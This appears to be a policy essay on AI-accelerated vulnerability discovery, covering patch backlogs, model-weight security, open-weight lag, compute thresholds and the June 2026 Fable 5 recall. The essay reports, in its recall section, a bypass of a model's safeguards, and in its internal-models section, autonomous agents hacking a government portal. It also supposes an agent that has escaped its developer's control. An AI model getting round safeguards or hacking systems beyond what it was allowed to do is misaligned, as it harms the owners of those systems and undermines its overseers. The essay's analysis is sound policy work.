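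In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: the flaw affects a system exposed to the public, attackers can exploit it automatically, it gives them control, and someone is already exploiting it. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. At one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws were that urgent, and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

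Updating systems quickly is also risky, because a bad update can spread as fast as a good one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### A sudden rise in reports

Suppose a software team receives 90 reports of flaws a month and can fix 100. Then a new AI model raises the number it receives to 300 a month for six months, after which reports return to normal. The result depends on how much spare capacity the team had:

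backlog = (reports per month − fixes per month) × length of the surge

time to clear it = backlog ÷ (fixes per month − normal reports per month)

| Fixes per month | Backlog after six months | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,200 | 10 years |
| 120 | 1,080 | 3 years |
| 200 | 600 | 5.5 months |

Increasing the team's capacity by 20 percent hardly reduces the peak, but it shortens the recovery by seven years. A manager who judged staffing by a normal month would have thought the extra people were idle.

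The team with a capacity of 100 can fix dangerous flaws before trivial ones. If 5 percent of the reports in the surge describe dangerous flaws, that is only 15 a month. But ranking flaws requires predicting what attackers will do, and a model that can combine three minor flaws into one serious attack makes the ranking less reliable.

Anthropic's reports to open-source projects give a real example. Openwall (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures in May.

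| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports grew by more than six for every additional patch. There were also 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real.

The gap may be smaller than it appears. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms, and its count can miss patches that developers publish without an advisory. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates before the November update. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details.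 By November, Anthropic had published the details of some flaws, but outsiders still could not check most of the total.

There is independent evidence of strain. In May, some volunteer developers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that an excess of reports forced bug-reporting programmes, including curl's, to close.

The organisations that install patches were already behind. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counted copies of known exploited flaws across the customers of Qualys, which sells patch-management software. The number grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations fixed more of them than ever, but the number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close such a gap.

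### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some equipment won't get patches because its maker has closed, stopped supporting it or never provided a way to update it. In the first half of 2026, CISA issued a separate directive on unsupported "edge" devices, such as routers and firewalls, which sit between a network and the internet. Many of these devices also can't run ordinary security software.

The owner can still control what reaches the machine. Suppose a hospital scanner shares a network with 4,000 computers. A filter in front of the scanner could let only one image server connect, and only with the few kinds of message the scanner needs. An attacker would first have to take over that server. A list of permitted messages works better here than a list of known attacks because it also blocks most attacks that nobody has seen. It can't block a harmful message that looks exactly like a permitted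 one.

For a sensor that only sends readings, engineers can use a data diode, a link with only a transmitter at the sensor's end and only a receiver at the other. Commands can't travel back along it, whatever software the attacker has, but they can still reach the sensor through a technician's laptop.

These measures make work slower. For instance, the scanner's manufacturer may no longer be able to fix faults remotely, so the hospital has to wait for an engineer. For equipment that keeps people alive, the hospital also needs a way to work without the network, and staff who have practised it.

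### Protecting model weights

AI developers have to defend their models' weights, the trained parameters, which attackers could steal and use to make their next attack stronger. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

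| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. A developer therefore can't reach a high level of security by perfecting one defence.

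According to SecurityWeek, RAND thinks some of the necessary measures could take five years, including hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a protected chip and completely isolated networks for training and research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses first on work that developers must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware.

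A developer that began a five-year programme when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would finish in April 2031. If AI hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow almost sixfold in the first year. More money can shorten some of the work, but adding a shielded room to a finished data centre would still take time.

A jump in AI capability can also make a company's existing defenses less effective. The security levels describe types of attacker, and a criminal group with a much better hacking model may be able to do what once took a state. IFP, a policy institute, expects AI to give less-resourced attackers more power in this way. A company that was safe from criminals would then need SL4 measures to stay safe from them.

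Limiting how much data can leave a network is a quicker form of protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the network's only outgoing link carries a gigabyte a day, copying the whole file over it takes 1,000 days, whoever the thief is. This limit suits unreleased models best, since a popular chatbot may send its users far more than a gigabyte of text a day. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out of the building on a disk.

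The limit doesn't help protect algorithms. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five security levels to training methods and design knowledge, and finds 44 ways to attack these insights. A developer can't protect them by securing a single file, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some can leak in a brief conversation.

### AI on both sides

Those who argue that AI will eventually favour defenders point out that a developer can search its own code for flaws before release, while an attacker usually has to wait until afterwards, and that a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic expects this to make software far safer than it is today. For now, AI finds flaws in old software faster than people can fix them.

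The best evidence in defenders' favour comes from organisations that control their own code. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in another version with an earlier Claude model. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which runs on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These figures come from Anthropic, but they describe finished repairs, which matter more than reports of flaws.

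Exploitation also did not surge in early 2026. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in earlier periods, even though published flaws rose 45 percent from the previous half-year. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3 percent, roughly the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger was overhyped.

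His data end in June, when few attackers could have had a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and evidence of exploitation often appears months later. The shorter time to exploitation and the growing backlog are less reassuring. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that disclosures of serious flaws reached 8,539 in the second quarter, double the number a year earlier, and that newly exploited ones rose by as much as 40 percent. The NCSC found that attackers in the autumn mostly used known weaknesses, which fits a transition in which slow repair does more damage than sophisticated new exploits. That transition could be short for browsers that update themselves but may last many years for hospitals.

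Defenders may not stay ahead afterwards. Attackers can find a patched flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the code, and AI makes that comparison faster. Developers also keep writing new code, which can contain new flaws. The larger problem for planning is that an AI search finds only the flaws its model can detect. If an attacker has a better model, or a better method that nobody has published, code that passed every search last year may still have many exploitable flaws.

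Defenders can get a more lasting benefit by using AI to change how the software works, for example by translating old C code into Rust or writing proofs. A checked proof that a program never writes outside its memory still holds against a stronger attacker, provided the hardware behaves as assumed.

### What redesign costs

Google found that safer code could also save time. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than similar changes in C++, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. Many of the same programmers wrote in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but Google's teams may have chosen Rust for the jobs that suited it.

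The savings apply to new code. Google focused on new code and left much of the old code in place, and Android's improvement still took six years. Google's Chrome developers have also replaced the parts of the browser that read images, fonts and other data from websites, since an attacker can put anything in that data. A company that can't afford a complete rewrite could start with the same parts of its own software.

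Attackers would have other ways in even if software had no flaws. Among the 2025 intrusions where Mandiant identified the entry point, 32 percent began with exploits and 11 percent with voice phishing, in which a caller deceives an employee. Some callers persuaded help desks to reset an employee's password, which works regardless of the programming language the software is written in.

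## Policies for a capability that arrives early

When a company first trains a model that can do something dangerous, few people can use it. Later, other companies train similar models, and eventually someone releases an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the time during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare:

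adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

A government can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability better or by delaying its wide availability. An algorithmic breakthrough can shorten the buffer at both ends, because nobody forecasts the new method and it also makes the capability cheaper to reproduce.

### How far behind the followers are

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets more capability from the compute they already have.

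Suppose a leading company trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller laboratory with 10²⁴, and both use the same methods. If efficiency triples every year, the laboratory catches up with the company's present capability after:

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a smaller laboratory has a hundredth of that compute. If better algorithms make training ten times more efficient each year, the laboratory can match the model in two years. At 60-fold a year, it needs about 13 months. It would take longer if the company kept its best methods secret. By the time the laboratory catches up to that model, the same gains have raised the company's effective compute to 10²⁸ FLOP without any new chips. The leader therefore tends to meet each new danger first, so a government can look there for early signs of it.

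Actual lags in hacking ability have been shorter. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It tested them on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
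|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 7-month figure is for GLM-5.2. On the long attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was already seven months old and had not been the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also made no special effort to optimize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

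The downloadable models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though repetition doesn't help with a step the model can never do.

None of this shows how soon an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI says its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of spring 2026. If the lag had stayed at 4 to 7 months, an equivalent would have been available to download between early August and early November. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was the strongest open-weight model in a later joint test by British and American government evaluators, but The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive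 tasks. That is consistent with the estimate, since less than four months had passed since Mythos Preview.

A buffer of this length is enough to install ordinary patches, but not for the hospital to replace its equipment.

The buffer can also disappear. Toner concedes that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Nobody can recall downloaded models, and their untapped capability is an overhang much like the one that reasoning training exploited.

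### Who got Mythos Preview, and what they fixed

Anthropic tried to use the buffer through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model before its public release. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) names Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft among the 12 companies that joined at the start, and about 50 organisations soon had access. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

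OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, instead lets individual security workers prove their identity and lets companies apply for whole teams. Those admitted meet fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. The programme reaches more people than Glasswing, but an identity check is weaker evidence of what someone intends to do than of who they are.

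The large software companies have fixed many security flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by its November release, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly updates. It is unclear how much of this Glasswing caused, since these companies also had other AI tools.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have gone much more slowly, and the count is disputed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws and found 5,276 distinct entries that Anthropic had not withdrawn, only 217 of them fixed. That is about 4 percent, whereas Anthropic's separate dashboard shows 12 percent of reported flaws fixed. Garrity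 also calculates the fixes as 0.6 percent of all candidate flaws, which seems too harsh because most of the candidates were still unchecked.

His other findings are harder to dismiss. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed. An earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), covered flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Eighteen flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity.

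VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data, but Anthropic also says it has too few people to check findings. In October it introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. The results no longer have to wait for Anthropic to check them, but the tool gives more work to people who had already asked the company to slow down.

### Objections to choosing the defenders

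When a private company decides who gets a defensive tool first, others have to wait. Anthropic's rule is defensible, since a fix in a widely used program also protects people outside Glasswing. But Anthropic also gains from the arrangement, which Schneier called a "fantastic PR move", and the organisations it turns down have nowhere to appeal. A US executive order of June 2026 partly addresses this by asking developers to choose such partners together with the government. That adds some public accountability, but also the risk that officials favour their own contractors or allies.

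Any such rule leaves out most organisations. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need these capabilities. If the number is 200,000, the 200 Glasswing partners are 0.1 percent of them.

Patches can even make things worse for those who install them late, because a patch shows an attacker where the flaw was. In November, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) summarised a Google finding that at least one criminal or state operation no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. The thousand fixes Microsoft releases each month protect a laptop that updates overnight, but they also help attackers find flaws in a machine that gets updates only twice a year.

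More partners also means more chances of a leak. If each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing control of an account, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one loss is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent with 50 partners

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent with 200 partners

Anthropic can close a stolen account because the weights stay on servers it controls, but it can't do anything about a stolen list of unpatched flaws.

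### Laws that count FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. California and New York set their line at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when a law passed will take this much three years later:

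10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The new model falls far below the threshold but can do the same damage. Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with a steady trend, but not with a breakthrough that cut the requirement tenfold in a month. Each reduction would also put many harmless models above the threshold.

Toner distinguishes between rules meant to watch the frontier, the most capable models at any time, and rules meant to control a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. No single compute threshold can do both. The training compute of notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year, so a threshold that follows the largest training runs should rise from 10²⁵ to about 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three years. A threshold that follows a fixed capability should fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period, so the first would be almost 1,900 times the second.

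Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they are only a first filter. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they train it, but they can test it for dangerous abilities only afterwards. A threshold spares small companies from expensive tests and helps regulators choose which models to examine first. This is a good argument for using thresholds to monitor frontier models, but they don't protect against a small model built with a new method, because nobody examines models below the threshold.

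The EU law partly provides for this. The European Commission can change the threshold, and the law lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The European Parliament and member states have at least three months to object to a change. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, taking account of their test results and number of users, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such models. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

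The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to measure hacking ability directly instead of counting FLOP, and has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A small model made by a clever method would qualify as easily as a huge one, provided that somebody tests it. The benchmark is classified, which keeps developers from training on the questions, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that secrecy may also let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

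### Testing before release

Government evaluators, including AISI, were testing unreleased models before the order. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed new agreements with developers in May 2026. The agreements cover models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

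Under the order, a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before its other trusted partners get it. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft allowed 90. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement. Thirty days is enough time for agencies to patch their browsers and servers and warn the operators of important systems, but not for most other work. The scheme also doesn't help with a model whose developer doesn't volunteer it.

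The order also created a clearinghouse, at least formally, to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the results and prioritize repairs. This addresses the right bottleneck. Agencies had 30 days to set it up, and Anthropic promised at the end of June to take part. There is little public evidence so far that it has sped up repairs, and the figures for open-source patches in November don't show any such effect.

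### The June recall

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to trusted Glasswing partners. On June 12, ten days after the president signed an order based on voluntary cooperation, the government issued a compulsory export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

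The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that no commercial model could stay on the market if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall. It later tested weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report.

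Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders can't see what else the government knew. But if Anthropic's tests are accurate, the recall removed very little capability from attackers. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that some American organisations got it back on June 26, and that the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

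The episode showed that the United States can have a model withdrawn within hours, though this works only while the developer holds the weights. It also showed that officials and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A scale would have helped in June, but companies that sell models shouldn't be the only ones to decide what counts as severe.

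Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. No such process existed when the directive arrived. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. A developer that can separate its users by nationality could at least comply without cutting off everyone.

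### Internal models and incident reports

A model can cause harm before anyone releases it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Tests scheduled just before release come too late to prevent such harm.

California's law deals with this more directly than the federal order, whose scheme covers models under development only if a company volunteers them. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developers make these assessments themselves, and much can change between summaries.

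Three laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline for a report | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, from January 1, 2027 |

Outsiders can't yet tell how well California's system works, because the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Reports also tend to arrive after harm or a near miss. A developer that discovers a much better training method has no incident to report, so none of these rules clearly requires it to tell anyone.

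Rehearsal is the least developed of these policies. CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. An exercise for the kind of jump seen in 2026 would need to test different decisions, such as which of several thousand simultaneous flaws to fix first and who may order a hospital to disconnect. CISA's directive sets a three-day deadline for urgent flaws in the government's own systems, but it doesn't bind private hospitals.

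### Warnings between governments

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement in June 2026. AISI mentions that the spring's jumps in hacking ability prompted "international warnings to act". Such warnings are not binding, but the timing of this one was reasonable because, even by the shortest estimate of the lag, open-weight models were still about two months from matching Mythos Preview.

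Governments also need a way to tell rivals that an incident was not an attack. If an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control breaks into a Chinese power company from an American data centre, the Chinese government may take it for a deliberate attack. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet for the talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI.

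Neither announcement defined an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and which people would answer at each end of the channel. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. By December, the two sides had agreed to the channel, but neither had reported using it. Even a working channel would only help contain a misunderstanding after an incident.

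### Limiting spread, building resilience or slowing down

In her essay, Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking up model weights and building in safeguards. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the related objection that nuclear controls have required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because bombs depend on a scarce material.

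These objections apply to permanent control. Toner supports a delay of months or years, and when she presses people who speak of nonproliferation, many say they do too. Delay works against a surprise of disclosure, in which one company already has the capability and everyone else is about to learn of it. It doesn't help when someone else discovers the method independently.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. From May to November, the number of patches for Anthropic's open-source findings rose by about 100 a month. At that rate, defenders could patch about 300 of the reported flaws still open in another three months, and patching them all would take almost four years. Paying more people to write and check patches would therefore do more for open-source software than a few extra months of secrecy.

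That is one form of resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the broader aim as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. For the hospital, this could mean isolating its scanners and practising how to work without the network. If they are in place beforehand, these measures help with any kind of surprise, including a break in trend that gives no warning. But they take time to install, and Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. Some attacks may also have no affordable defence.

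Slowing development is meant for capabilities that arrive early. After Meta's chief AI officer warned about superintelligence in November, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. President Trump opposes any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

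A pause at the frontier would delay the next dangerous capability, and so the start of its buffer. It would not lengthen the buffer for a capability that already exists, because followers could keep working towards it. If only the leading companies paused, rivals four to seven months behind would catch up in about that time.

Algorithms complicate a pause further. A limit on large training runs is fairly easy to check, but research into better methods can continue on little hardware. Suppose such a limit lasts a year, while efficiency improves threefold and companies' stock of chips grows 4.1-fold. The first run after the limit ends could use:

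3 × 4.1 ≈ 12 times the previous effective compute

Without a pause, the companies might have made the same progress in several releases, which testers could have examined one by one. Governments would have to lift the limit in stages, with tests at each stage, to avoid one large step. The year would still help an organisation that used it to replace equipment, but one that only waited would face a larger surprise a year later.
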